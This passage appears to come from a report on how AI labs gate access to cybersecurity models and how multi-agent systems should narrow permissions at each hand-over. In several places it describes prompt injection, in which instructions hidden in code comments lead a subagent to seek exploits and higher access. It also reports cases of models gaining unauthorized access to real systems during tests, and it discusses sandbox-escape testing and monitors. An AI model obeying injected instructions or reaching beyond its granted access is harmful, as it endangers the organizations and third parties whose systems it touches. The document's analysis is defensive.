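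The server cannot determine in either case whether the code reader needs Red or whether the application belongs to the bank. OpenAI states that its approval covers access to models and doesn't set the customer's tools, environment or scope of work. It therefore advises customers to check each sensitive tool call against the approved scope, enforce separate limits on files and network access, and block the action if no review is available.

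This arrangement lets four agents misuse the higher tier when only one needs it. The code reader is the most worrying because it reads a lot of text that the analyst hasn't checked. An attacker who hid instructions in a code comment might get it to write an exploit for some other system, and with Red on, the model would be less likely to refuse.

**An ordinary orchestrator calls a high-tier worker.** Here the orchestrator, code reader and report writer use a project without Daybreak, and only the exploit tester has a key for the Red project. A Multi-agent request has only one tier setting, so the bank has to run the exploit tester separately and let the orchestrator call it as a tool.

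The server can run the same checks as before on the exploit tester's requests. If the orchestrator itself requests Red, the server returns an error. But the server can't detect that the exploit tester is following an ordinary agent's instructions, because the request comes from an approved project and looks just like one that an analyst wrote.

The orchestrator's access then depends on the small piece of software between the two agents. If the software forwards any instruction and returns the full answer, the orchestrator effectively has Red access without having the key, and so does anyone who can influence the orchestrator. If it instead accepts only the name of a test system and a suspected flaw, checks the system against a list, and returns a short result, the orchestrator gets the service it needs and little else. Of the three arrangements, this one comes closest to attenuation, but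 the bank has to build the software that limits access itself.

**A high-tier agent's output enters an ordinary agent's context.** The second arrangement usually leads to this one, because another agent has to read the exploit tester's findings. For example, the exploit tester might return a full exploit, which the orchestrator then passes to a report writer running on an ordinary model.

The server can check the report writer's project, model and tier, and its safeguards can examine the text. It may stop the request because the text contains an exploit. The request includes no proof that the exploit came from an approved agent testing the bank's own application, so it could look the same as one from a criminal who had pasted in a stolen exploit. OpenAI might be able to match the text with an earlier answer to the Red project, if it had kept that answer and searched for it.

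If the safeguards let the text through, an ordinary agent with command-line tools could run the exploit without making any request that needs Red, because an access tier controls only who can get the model to write the exploit.

The bank can avoid most of this by having the exploit tester return only the flaw's location, its severity and whether the test succeeded, which is enough for most reports. The exploit can go into storage that only the analysts can open. In the Agents API, the exploit tester would also need its own session and environment, because agents in the same session share their files.

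### How subagents share a rate limit

Starting more subagents doesn't raise the bank's rate limits. It divides the same organization-wide allowance among more callers.

Suppose each of the bank's 12 analysts runs an orchestrator with six subagents, for a total of 84 agents. If each agent sends 10 requests a minute, together they send 840, about 17% of the 5,000 a minute that OpenAI allows in its Build tier.

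The cost is harder to manage. If each request contains 20,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, the agents send 16.8 million tokens a minute. GPT-6.1 Sol costs $2 per million input tokens, so the bank would spend $33.60 a minute and use up the Build tier's $500 monthly allowance in about 15 minutes.

That is close to a worst case. Agents resend much of the same text with each request, and OpenAI charges only $0.10 per million tokens for cached input, which is text it has stored for reuse. If all the input were cached, the money would last about five hours, not counting the cost of the answers. Labs also limit tokens per minute, which could slow the agents down before the money ran out.

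Large orchestrations can also reach the request limit. A thousand subagents making 10 requests a minute each would send 10,000 requests a minute, which is the whole limit for Claude Fable 5.2 on Anthropic's Build tier. The Start tier allows 4,000, an average of four per subagent. Starting all the subagents at once may cause errors even below the limit. OpenAI returns a `slow_down` error when traffic grows too quickly, and each subagent then has to wait before trying again.

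These sums work best when every agent sends its own requests, as in Codex. A single Multi-agent request can contain the work of many subagents, so tokens are a better measure of its size.

If the agents use the same model, a busy code reader can delay the exploit tester even when they belong to different projects. The bank should prevent this by limiting the other projects, because a limit on the exploit tester's own project would cap its requests without reserving any capacity for it. If the organization may send 5,000 requests a minute and the bank caps all its ordinary projects at 4,000 combined, at least 1,000 remain for the exploit tester.

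The same goes for spending. Since July 2026, OpenAI has let customers set hard monthly limits for the organization and for each project, and requests fail once spending reaches the limit. A code reader that kept starting subagents could use up the organization's budget and stop the exploit tester in the middle of a test. If the code reader's project had its own limit, reaching it would stop only the work in that project.

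## Cloud platforms, resellers and products built on a restricted model

The bank could keep its report writer in-house, but many companies would rather buy a finished security product or hire a testing firm. The seller or testing firm then sends requests to the lab's model on the customer's behalf, and the lab has to decide whether to trust that business, its customers, or both. By default, OpenAI and Anthropic approve a company only for internal work, and the company needs further permission to serve anyone else.

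### OpenAI's ban on passing Daybreak on

Under Daybreak, OpenAI doesn't allow "resale, proxying, embedding, or downstream access" for outside customers and users. Resale means charging other people for access, and proxying means forwarding their requests through the approved company's account. Embedding means putting the model inside a product that others use. "Downstream access" seems to cover anyone else who would get access through the approved company or its customers. A company that already serves customers through OpenAI's API can still join if it enables Daybreak only for internal projects and users.

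Under a separate rule, the company may test a system it doesn't own if it has explicit authorization. The bank could therefore use its exploit tester on a supplier's payment software with the supplier's permission, but it couldn't let the supplier run the exploit tester.

A security consultant who tests a client's systems has authorization, and the client never uses the model. But the work might still count as a "customer-facing workflow", which OpenAI also forbids. OpenAI sends companies with externally facing workflows to a separate partner program, so a careful consultant would apply there.

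OpenAI may also struggle to notice when a customer breaks the ban. Suppose a supplier's agent asks the bank's orchestrator to check some code, and the orchestrator gives the job to the exploit tester. To OpenAI, the request looks like the bank's own work. This can happen without anyone at the bank deciding to resell access, if someone connects the orchestrator to a channel that outsiders can write to, such as a support inbox. To stay within the rules, the bank has to make the orchestrator check who sent each job.

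### OpenAI's partner program

OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* describes two kinds of partnership. In a product integration, the partner builds approved capabilities into its own product, with "bounded" workflows and "curated" outputs. Customers get a set of functions instead of open access to the model. In a managed service, the partner's trained staff operate the model and the customer receives the result.

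A company applies by sending OpenAI an interest form. If its plans look like a good fit, OpenAI's engineers help it build and test the product, including the safeguards. Sending the form doesn't guarantee a launch date or access to a model.

OpenAI names 16 partners, most of them well-known security companies. CrowdStrike uses the models to assess risks in customers' cloud systems. Sophos uses them to check whether an attacker could exploit a weakness, and its process includes review by analysts. SentinelOne uses them to help its experts examine code, malware and evidence of break-ins.

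Human involvement seems to vary. Proofpoint's AI agent investigates security incidents and recommends next steps, and people control those steps. Abnormal says it uses the models to investigate and respond to odd behavior by people, service accounts and AI agents, and to catch malicious AI "at machine speed". That would leave little time for anyone to review each request.

These one-sentence marketing descriptions don't show exactly how the products work, but a partner's customer may well be buying the work of an agent that writes its own prompts. OpenAI would then have approved the partner and the product's design, but the agent would send individual prompts that nobody at either company had read. OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone vets the partners' customers.

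### Anthropic's three types of external use

Anthropic draws a similar line but defines the permitted arrangements more precisely. Internal use covers security work on an organization's own code, products and infrastructure, and independent bug bounty research that follows the bounty's rules. Work for customers, or on a product they use, counts as external use, which Anthropic divides into three types.

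| Type | What the customer gets | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Managed service | Finished work that the provider's staff have reviewed | Open to applications |
| Constrained product | A defensive product, with no way to direct the model or see its raw output | Open for Defense Access only, with data retention |
| Unconstrained product | Any other customer-facing product, such as one that lets customers prompt the model | Not yet open |

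A company must first get approval for internal use, then apply again for each service or product it wants to offer. A penetration testing firm with Red Team Access therefore can't use that access for clients until it gets a second approval, usually for a managed service. If a bank relies on outside testers, Anthropic wants the testing firm to apply rather than have the bank add the testers to its own workspace.

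The second application has fairly few requirements. For a managed service, the company explains how the service runs, who operates the model and what customers receive. For a constrained product, it explains what the product does, who uses it and how they interact with it. In both cases, the company also names a security contact and an officer who signs off, and accepts a special agreement for partners. Anthropic aims to decide in about a week. The listed requirements don't include vetting each customer, so Anthropic relies on the provider and on the limits built into the service.

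Anthropic treats serving customers without approval as a violation of the program's terms and grounds for removal. Companies that use the API can keep customer traffic in a workspace that doesn't have the grant. Companies on a Team plan can't separate traffic this way, so they shouldn't serve customers from that organization until Anthropic approves the service.

Data retention rules are also stricter for outside customers. Some organizations have an exemption that lets them use Fable or Mythos without Anthropic storing their data, but it covers only internal use. This makes sense because Anthropic knows less about the people behind a product's requests.

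### When the customer is an AI agent

The definitions of the three types don't mention customers that are AI agents. Anthropic sorts products by who directs the model and who sees its output, and both questions still apply when the customer is software. The answers can change, though, as they do with the bank's orchestrator.

If an AI orchestrator orders a penetration test from a managed service, tiered access still works quite well. An employee of the testing firm reads the order, decides what to ask the model and reviews the findings before sending them back. The orchestrator has no more influence over the model than a human client would.

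The employee still has to find out whether the orchestrator may order the test. An agent might name the wrong system, or another company's, and sound as confident as if it were right. The firm should probably confirm the scope with a person at the bank. If client agents placed hundreds of orders a day, the firm's staff might start approving reports after only a glance.

The provider's staff may also use their own agents. Anthropic says that the staff "use Claude" and review the deliverables, which doesn't require them to write every prompt. An employee could give one instruction to an orchestrator that starts 50 subagents, then read the final report. That would seem to fit the definition of a managed service even if the client's agent had written the order and the provider's agents had written all the prompts. A human would then check the model's work only at the end, which is too late if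 a subagent has already attacked the wrong system.

A constrained product depends on the developer writing the instructions. The customer might upload some code and choose a type of scan, and the product inserts the code into the developer's prompt. But instructions hidden in the code could redirect the model, which is known as prompt injection. A human customer could try this deliberately, while an agent could upload a file that an attacker had tampered with, without anyone at the customer's company knowing.

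Hiding the raw output limits the damage a hijacked model can do, because it can't easily return a working exploit through a product that shows only a severity score. But an attacker's agent could still learn from the scores by submitting thousands of slightly different files, so a product that is safe for a person making ten requests a day may need strict limits when its customers are agents.

A developer can also easily turn a constrained product into an unconstrained one. For example, the developer of a scanner with an upload button and a menu might make it more useful to agents by adding an interface that accepts instructions in plain English and passes them to the model. The model and the customers would be the same, but customers could now direct the model, so under Anthropic's definition the product would need a type of approval that isn't available.

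The bank's report-writing product is harder to classify. Suppose the outside company gives the model the location and severity of each flaw, then sends the model's report straight to the bank. The bank can't direct the model, but it sees the model's text, which seems a lot like raw output. If the model instead fills in fields that the product checks and places in a template, the company has a better case for calling the product constrained. OpenAI's word "curated" is unclear in much the same way.

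The simplest answer is for the reporting company to use an ordinary model. The company would need no special approval, and at worst a classifier would block some of the reports. The bank would be sending the company findings without sharing its access to the restricted model. If the bank gave the company its API key so that the reports would go through, it would be sharing access in a way OpenAI forbids.

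### Linking an approval to a cloud account

Many companies buy AI models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft because they already rent servers there. The cloud company stands between the lab and the customer, but the customer's own programs write the prompts. Anthropic therefore vets the customer and links the approval to the customer's cloud account.

The bank would create a free Anthropic account and prove control of the cloud account by running a command or setting up a role there. It would then apply to the Cyber Verification Program and, if approved, turn on its tier for the linked account. Anthropic says the details depend on the route.

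| Route | What the customer links | Special conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Platform on AWS | AWS account | None listed |
| Claude Platform on Google Cloud | Google Cloud project | None listed |
| Google Cloud Agent Platform | Google Cloud project | A safety addendum, and data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location |
| Microsoft Foundry | Azure subscription | The customer must deploy a Claude model first |
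| Amazon Bedrock | AWS account | A data retention exemption, for now |
| Third-party platforms | Account on the platform | The platform provides an enrollment link, and Specialized Access isn't available |

A customer can link up to ten AWS accounts or Google Cloud projects, and can add one later without a new application. Access to Mythos takes longer than access to the other models. Access through a cloud company starts about five business days after approval, once the customer has accepted a private offer in the company's marketplace.

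As with a workspace, turning on Red Team Access for an AWS account would presumably relax the safeguards for every program there that can call Claude. The same account might also host the bank's website and payroll software. Anthropic advises customers to keep each grant in its own workspace, role or cloud account, which for the bank would mean a separate account with little in it besides the exploit tester.

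Third-party platforms work differently from the products in the previous section, whose developers get approval to serve their customers. On a third-party platform, the bank applies in its own name and links its account, so Anthropic knows which company it has approved. This could be a good model for longer chains, because the principal gets the approval instead of the company in the middle. The arrangement works only if the platform keeps its customers' traffic separate and correctly identifies which requests come from the bank.

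### Why Anthropic limits access on Bedrock

Bedrock is Amazon's service for models from several labs. The program requires human review of automated safety flags by default, and Bedrock doesn't yet support it, so Anthropic limits the program there. If a classifier flagged a series of requests from the bank, Anthropic's staff couldn't look at them to decide whether the exploit tester was doing its job or something had gone wrong.

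For now, only organizations with a data retention exemption can use the program on Bedrock. This is presumably because Anthropic has already agreed not to store their data, so they lose little by using a service where Anthropic's staff can't review flags.

Anthropic plans to open Bedrock to more customers through Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*). Eligible customers will be able to keep the data in cloud infrastructure they control. The system isn't generally available yet, so most Bedrock customers have to wait, ask for an exemption or use Claude Platform on AWS.

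OpenAI offers both Daybreak tiers on Bedrock, so Amazon's service can evidently carry restricted models. The difference comes from what each lab requires. OpenAI lists one Bedrock model name for GPT-5.6 Sol under the Blue tier and another for GPT-5.6-Cyber under the Red tier, but none for GPT-6 Cyber.

In OpenAI's API, the bank's agents can choose their own tier if their key allows it. Putting the tier in the model's name could help the bank control them. On Bedrock, the bank could let the code reader call only the ordinary model and reserve the Cyber model for the exploit tester. The code reader's requests for the Cyber model would then fail, even if it had been tricked into making them.

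### The April 2026 Mythos incident

Labs also give access to contractors that don't sell anything to end users, such as companies that evaluate new models. In April 2026, a group of outsiders reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Claude Mythos Preview.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). It did not confirm the report, but said it had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected Anthropic's own systems.

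Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) cites an unnamed source and documentation its reporters viewed. It reports that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it and had used it regularly since. The group combined information from a data breach at another company with the access of one member, who worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models. The source also claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models.

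The group supported its story with screenshots and a live demonstration, so it very likely had access. Its claims about how it used the model have less support. Bloomberg's source said the group hadn't used Mythos for cybersecurity, and SiliconANGLE added that it reportedly avoided offensive tasks to escape detection. The source may also have had a personal stake in the story, since *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) cites a TechCrunch report that this person was the contractor's employee.

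Press reports at the time didn't identify the vendor, and Anthropic doesn't seem to have published the results of its investigation. It's therefore impossible to say whether the vendor broke its agreement with Anthropic or had poor security, or whether Anthropic had given it more access than it needed.

David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, wasn't surprised by the leak. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, that thousands of people probably had access across the roughly 40 companies Anthropic had let in. Access that broad is a good reason to expect leaks, but this one reportedly came through a contractor that tested models. If so, Anthropic was trusting even more people than its list of customers suggested.

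Anthropic presumably trusted the vendor, which trusted its employee, who let in a group that neither company had chosen. The stricter logins and managed devices that labs now require for their upper tiers would make this harder, but they wouldn't stop an insider from typing in prompts for friends. An agent that takes instructions from outsiders poses the same problem.

The reported behavior also exposes a weakness in monitoring. If the account is right, the group was still using Mythos when the story came out, for work unrelated to hacking. Classifiers that look for dangerous requests won't flag harmless questions from an unapproved person, so the lab or vendor would have to detect that the person wasn't approved.

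### What Anthropic now asks of its testers

Anthropic later set rules for outside testers in response to other incidents. In July, it reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems while running without cybersecurity safeguards. A misconfigured testing environment at an outside company had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had been relying largely on a single layer of defense.

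Every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards must now commit to a list of practices. By default, tests should run in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, whose only outside connection is to the model's API. Testers should keep the API keys outside the sandbox. Before the real tests begin, they should let the model try to break out under close supervision. Each prompt should state which targets and actions are allowed. A monitor should watch the model and, if it leaves that scope, alert a person and end the run.

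These practices mainly defend against the model. They would do much less to stop an employee from sharing access, which is what reportedly happened in April. Keeping keys out of the sandbox stops an agent from reading them but doesn't stop a person who already has them. A contractor needs protection against both the model and its own employees, and so does any company that runs agents on a restricted model for its customers.

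Anthropic was also working on similar practices for partners with access to Mythos 5. That would extend the rules from companies that test a model to companies that use it for their own defense. Agents used for defense often need to reach real systems, so a sealed sandbox may not be practical.

### The US proposal to make cloud companies check customers

The US government once proposed allowing resale but requiring resellers to check their customers, whereas the labs mostly forbid resale.

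The idea goes back to an executive order that President Trump issued in January 2021 about foreign hackers who rent American computing infrastructure. Three years later, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published a draft rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). It would have required American providers of infrastructure as a service (rented servers, storage and similar resources) to verify the identity of their foreign customers. According to the bureau's announcement of the draft, foreign resellers would have needed their own customer identification programs.

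The American provider would also have had to make sure that its foreign resellers did the checks, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*. The draft included procedures for the government to ban or set conditions on particular foreign customers or whole foreign jurisdictions.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, agreed with the goal of the proposed measures but argued in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that several flaws would make them ineffective.

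The proposal seems to have stalled. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, lists it as not finalized, based on a copy from March 2025. VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, written no earlier than 2026, describes the final rule as still pending and says that providers would have a year to comply once it is issued. VOVE ID is a weak source because it has a commercial interest in such rules, but it would have little reason to overlook one that had already been finalized.

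A rule like this would fill one gap in the labs' programs, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic says it requires partners to verify each customer's identity. But the draft dealt with foreign customers, and a domestic criminal could misuse a hacking product just as easily. A verified name also doesn't show that the customer has permission to attack a particular system.

Identity checks also get weaker as the chain gets longer. The reseller might verify a software company whose product takes orders from the bank's orchestrator. The reseller's records would correctly name the software company, but the requests would come from a bank the reseller had never heard of. The duty would have to apply again at each sale, and every company in the chain would have to keep records linking its customer's requests to the requests it sends on.

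Anthropic had no way to apply the export controls of June 2026 to foreign nationals alone, which shows how much detail such records might need. Knowing that its customer was an American bank wouldn't have been enough, since the bank may employ foreign analysts who work through agents.

The hardest case would be a service that sold single model calls to any agent that could pay, without requiring an account. The seller would still need its own account with the lab, so the lab would see all the traffic as the seller's. OpenAI's ban on resale would keep Daybreak out of such a service, and Anthropic would presumably class the service as an unconstrained product. The seller could still resell ordinary models where their terms allowed it, but if an agent misused one, the seller might have only a payment record to give the lab.

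## Credentials that narrow permission at each hand-over

To show a lab who authorized its work and what limits they set, an agent has to present a credential that records each hand-over and enforces attenuation, which means that no hand-over can add permissions. A payment record can show only who bought a model call, and an API key can show only whose account sent it.

Suppose the bank's analyst wants the orchestrator to check two code repositories, one for payments and one for the mobile app. The analyst allows it the lab's high tier, 500 model calls and two hours. The orchestrator starts a code reader and gives it one repository, the ordinary tier, 200 calls and 15 minutes. The bank's code server controls access to the repositories and the lab controls access to the tier, so both need a way to check these limits.

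### Token exchange

OAuth is a widely used standard that lets a program use a service on someone's behalf without their password. In a typical use, you let a calendar app read your flight bookings, which involves one hand-over, from you to the app. If an orchestrator passes its own OAuth token to every subagent, the code server cannot distinguish between them.

Jones and colleagues (2020), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, set out a way to trade one token for another. The standard is also known as RFC 8693. In the bank's case, the exchange could work like this:

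1. The orchestrator passes the code reader a token that names the analyst as the person being represented and the orchestrator as the program acting for them.
2. The code reader sends this token to the bank's authorization server, which issues tokens, along with a second token that proves its own identity. It also names the service it wants to use and the permissions it wants.
3. The server checks both tokens against the bank's policy. The first token can include a `may_act` entry that says who is allowed to act for the analyst.
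4. The server returns a new token for the code reader, which might last only a minute.

Simplified, the new token might contain this:

```
{
  "sub": "analyst@bank.example",
  "scope": "payments-repo:read",
  "act": {
    "sub": "code-reader",
    "act": { "sub": "orchestrator" }
  }
}
```

The top-level `sub` entry identifies the analyst. The outer `act` entry identifies the agent acting now, and the one nested inside it identifies the agent that acted before. If the code reader doesn't send the second token, the result is impersonation, and the code server can't tell the code reader from the analyst.

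The standard allows the new token to carry less permission than the old one but doesn't require it, so narrowing depends on the authorization server's policy. Under the standard, services are also meant to ignore earlier actors when they decide whether to allow a request. The code server can record that the orchestrator was involved, but it isn't supposed to refuse the request for that reason.

The record of earlier actors may not be reliable either. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard has no common rules for preserving, extending or validating the chain over several exchanges. The draft proposes six ways to do this, which differ partly in how much of the chain they disclose.

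### Macaroons

With token exchange, an agent has to contact the authorization server every time it wants a narrower token. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) presents a token that any holder can narrow by adding restrictions, called caveats, without contacting anyone.

Macaroons rely on HMAC, a function that turns a key and a message into a short code. Nobody can produce the right code without the key or work backward from the code to the key. If the lab issued macaroons, it would start with a secret key *K* and a public identifier, and compute a first signature:

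*s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, identifier)

Each caveat then gets a new signature, with the previous signature as the key:

*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "at most two hours")

*s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, "ordinary tier only")

The macaroon contains the identifier, the caveats and only the latest signature. The orchestrator, which holds *s*₁, can add "ordinary tier only" and give the result to the code reader. To remove that caveat, the code reader would need *s*₁, which it can't calculate from *s*₂. When the macaroon comes back with a request, the lab recalculates the signature from *K* and compares it with the one in the macaroon. It then checks that the request satisfies every caveat. If one caveat allows two hours and a later one allows 15 minutes, the shorter limit applies.

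This suits an orchestrator with a thousand subagents, since it can make a narrower macaroon for each one on its own. But a macaroon works for whoever holds it, unless a caveat restricts who can use it. If the orchestrator leaves its own macaroon in a shared folder, the code reader can use it to access the high tier.

Only the service that issued a macaroon can check it, because checking requires *K*. The bank's code server couldn't check a macaroon from the lab, so the bank would need one macaroon for code and another for model calls. Birgisson and colleagues outline a public-key version that avoids this problem.

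A caveat can require proof from a third party. For example, the orchestrator's macaroon might work only with a fresh statement from the bank's approval service that the analyst's job is still open. The approval service would issue the statement as a second macaroon, which could last for a few minutes or seconds. The lab could verify it without a direct relationship with the approval service.

The lab might still not learn who the analyst is. In the *Macaroons* paper's main example, a storage service lets a user read a file without learning the user's name. That protects privacy, but a lab that vets people would probably want the name, or at least a stable label for each person.

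*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes CAPMAS, a system that adapts macaroons for AI agents. CAPMAS selects permissions to fit the meaning of a task and then puts them in macaroons. The cryptography keeps later agents from expanding those permissions, but it can't correct a first selection that was too broad.

### Signed delegation records

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, put more emphasis on the person. They extend OAuth and OpenID Connect, a related standard for logging in, and use three tokens:

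- The user's ID token comes from an identity provider, such as the bank's login system, and identifies the analyst.
- The agent-ID token identifies the agent. It can also describe the agent's abilities, its limitations and its relationships to other AI systems.
- The delegation token, signed by the analyst, refers to the other two tokens and authorizes this agent to act for this person. It should also say when the permission expires or how to check whether the analyst has withdrawn it.

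A service that trusts the identity provider can check all three before it grants access. This would give a lab a link between the request and a particular person whom the lab or the bank has vetted, which a service account's token does not provide.

The design mainly covers a person authorizing an agent. If the orchestrator starts a thousand subagents, the analyst can hardly sign a delegation token for each one carefully. South and colleagues warn that people who get too many permission prompts start approving them without reading them. The orchestrator could sign for its subagents instead, but each service would then need a way to compare the orchestrator's grant with the analyst's.

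*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), another proposed extension, requires a service to validate the entire delegation chain and prohibits any step from granting more permission than the delegator holds. It also recommends time limits and lets services cap the length of a chain.

| | Token exchange | Macaroon | Signed delegation record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who issues a narrower credential | The authorization server | Any holder | The person delegating |
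| Is narrowing guaranteed? | No, it depends on policy | Holders can add limits but not remove them | No, limits on scope are optional |
| Who can check it | Services that trust the authorization server | The service that issued the original | Services that trust the identity provider |
| Does it name the person and the agent? | Yes, if the server includes both | Not necessarily | Yes |

### Calculating what each agent may do

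The three designs carry permissions but leave open how to work out what a subagent should get. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, gives a precise rule:

*S*(*pᵢ*) = *S*(*pᵢ*₋₁) ⊓ *S*_role(*pᵢ*)

Here *pᵢ* is an agent, *pᵢ*₋₁ is the party that delegated to it, and *S* is a set of permissions, or scope. An agent may take an action only if its own role allows it and the party that delegated to it was also allowed to take it.

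Each scope has four parts, (*R*, *A*, *D*, *X*). These are the permitted resources, the permitted types of action, the permitted classes of data, and the combinations of actions that are prohibited. The symbol ⊓ combines two scopes:

*S*₁ ⊓ *S*₂ = (*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂)

The first three parts keep only what both scopes share, while the fourth keeps every prohibition from either scope. Software outside the AI model does the calculation, so an agent can't get a wider scope by arguing for one. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) uses much the same principle, taking the intersection of all the permissions along the chain and leaving out any that have expired.

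Suppose the bank's standard role for a code reader covers the payments and website repositories. The rule, extended to calls and time, then gives this result:

| | Orchestrator has | Code reader's role allows | Code reader gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repositories | Payments, mobile app | Payments, website | Payments |
| Tiers | Ordinary, high | Ordinary | Ordinary |
| Calls | 500 | 200 | 200 |
| Time | Two hours | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |

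The code reader loses access to the website repository because the analyst never granted it. If the orchestrator had only ten minutes left when it started the code reader, the code reader would get ten minutes.

Muruaga adds a delegation budget with six ceilings:

*B* = (δ_max, β_max, ρ_max, σ_max, κ, cost_max)

The six ceilings limit the number of hand-overs, the total "blast radius" (a score for how much damage the agents' actions could do), irreversible effects, data sensitivity, the mixing of domains, and computing cost. Each hand-over can lower a ceiling but not raise it, and each agent inherits a record of what the chain has already used. None of the six limits the number of model calls, so the bank would have to add that limit or express it as a computing cost.

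### A refused request

Six minutes and 40 calls into its work, the code reader finds a comment in the payments code where an attacker has hidden an instruction to write a working exploit for the mobile app. The code reader follows the instruction and asks for the mobile app's code and a high-tier model.

The bank has placed a gateway, a program that checks each request, in front of the code server and the lab. The code reader still has 160 calls and nine minutes left, but its scope includes neither the mobile app nor the high tier, so the gateway refuses both requests. The orchestrator has permission for both, but the gateway checks only the scope of the agent making the request.

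If the bank really needed an exploit, the orchestrator could start an exploit tester with its own high-tier grant. The attacker might then try to trick the orchestrator into starting one. Narrowing the code reader's permissions doesn't prevent that, but it forces the attacker to influence a second agent.

### What researchers have proved and measured

Muruaga proves two theorems about systems that follow the rule. The first is that the resources an agent can reach within its remaining blast-radius budget never increase from one party in the chain to the next. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because each agent has the same resources as the previous one or fewer, the same ceiling or a lower one, and at least as much of the budget already used. The reach doesn't have to shrink, and it stays the same if every role is as broad as the one before it.

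The second theorem is about dangerous combinations of actions. The bank might allow an agent to read confidential code and to send email outside the bank, but not to do both in one session. If the bank's list of prohibited pairs covers every outcome it wants to prevent, and the gateway checks actions one at a time, no series of permitted actions can produce one of those outcomes.

The evaluation has 3,154 test cases, but only 99 directly test delegation chains. Those chains had two to eight hand-overs, and the software gave the expected answer every time, including 76 refusals. Most of the other cases test whether an attacker-controlled agent can still do harm.

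| Test | Type of attack | Success without the rules | Success with the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | Stealing data | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent | Direct harm | 100% | 60.4% |
| Agent Security Bench | Disruptive | 100% | 0% |
| Agent Security Bench | Stealthy | 100% | 30% |
| AgentDojo | Sending data out | 75–100% | 0% |
| AgentDojo | Destruction | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo | Manipulation | 90.5% | 12.1% |

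In the first two benchmarks, the software had to judge an attacker's tool call without a live model, so the 100% figures reflect the design of the test and don't measure how easily an attack can fool a real model. In AgentDojo, the test inserted the attacker's call after a live model's first legitimate call. This is a sensible way to test the rules separately from the model's resistance.

The rules work well against attacks that need two steps, such as reading data and then sending it somewhere. They are much weaker against a single harmful action that the agent is allowed to take, which explains the 60.4%. They depend heavily on the list of prohibited pairs. When Muruaga removed one pair, successful data theft in InjecAgent rose from 0% to 39.9%. An attack that split reading and sending between two sessions also succeeded, because the software starts a new history for each session.

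The agent also completed fewer legitimate user tasks. Across 949 AgentDojo cases, its completion rate fell by 13.9 percentage points under the strict rules and by 8.6 points with simulated human approvals. The permission check took less than a quarter of a millisecond in 99% of cases on an otherwise idle laptop processor, not counting network delays. All the benchmarks are synthetic, so the effect on legitimate work in a real bank could be quite different.

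Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, looked at how a company could add agents to its existing permission system. Their system stores each delegation as a link in a graph. They prove that an agent can access something only if three conditions hold: a person has permission to access it, an unbroken chain of valid delegations runs from that person to the agent, and the agent has an active session in the right area of work. They leave each field to define what counts as narrower permission, so they don't prove that every hand-over narrows it.

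The extra links slowed permission checks in simulated versions of Google Drive and Slack. In the largest simulation, with 1,000 users, 500 agents and about 786,000 stored relations, the median check took 6.8 milliseconds, compared with 5.3 without agents. The average more than doubled because a few checks were very slow. The comparison is a little unfair to the new system, which also had to record new delegations during the test. A few extra milliseconds hardly matter for a model call that takes several seconds.

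Tallam reports that a test version of the core software narrowed permissions correctly in every trial and made its decisions in under ten microseconds. It hasn't yet been benchmarked with live agents.

### Three subagents with 200 calls each

Suppose the orchestrator starts three code readers and gives each 200 calls. Every hand-over follows the rule, because 200 is less than the orchestrator's 500, but together the readers can make 600 calls.

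The first theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only a single path from the analyst down to one agent, and the three code readers are on different paths. A token with a 200-call limit also can't record how many calls its holder has made, let alone how many the other two have.

One solution is to split the allowance in advance. With 166 calls each, the three code readers can make at most 498 in total. This needs no shared count, but if one reader finishes after 20 calls, the other two can't use its remaining 146. It also relies on the orchestrator to divide the allowance honestly.

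The more reliable solution is for a server to keep one count for the whole job. If the orchestrator has made 60 calls and two code readers have each used their full 200, the third can make only 40 before the server stops it. The server has to check and update the count in one step. Otherwise, two code readers could send requests at the same moment when the count is at 499, and both would get through. Muruaga requires this for budgets, and the second theorem also assumes that subagents working in parallel wait their turn for a decision.

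Macaroons make the shared count fairly easy, because every macaroon derived from the orchestrator's starts with the same identifier. The lab could count all calls with that identifier against the limit of 500. Token exchange creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one, so the authorization server would have to add a job number to each.

The server also has to track every call. The lab can do this if all the calls go to the same account, and the bank's gateway can if no agent can bypass it. As with rate limits, a count of tokens would be more informative than a count of calls when subagents share a request.

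### Withdrawing permission partway through a task

Suppose the analyst discovers after six minutes that an attacker has taken over the orchestrator, and cancels the job. The code reader's credential does not expire for another nine minutes.

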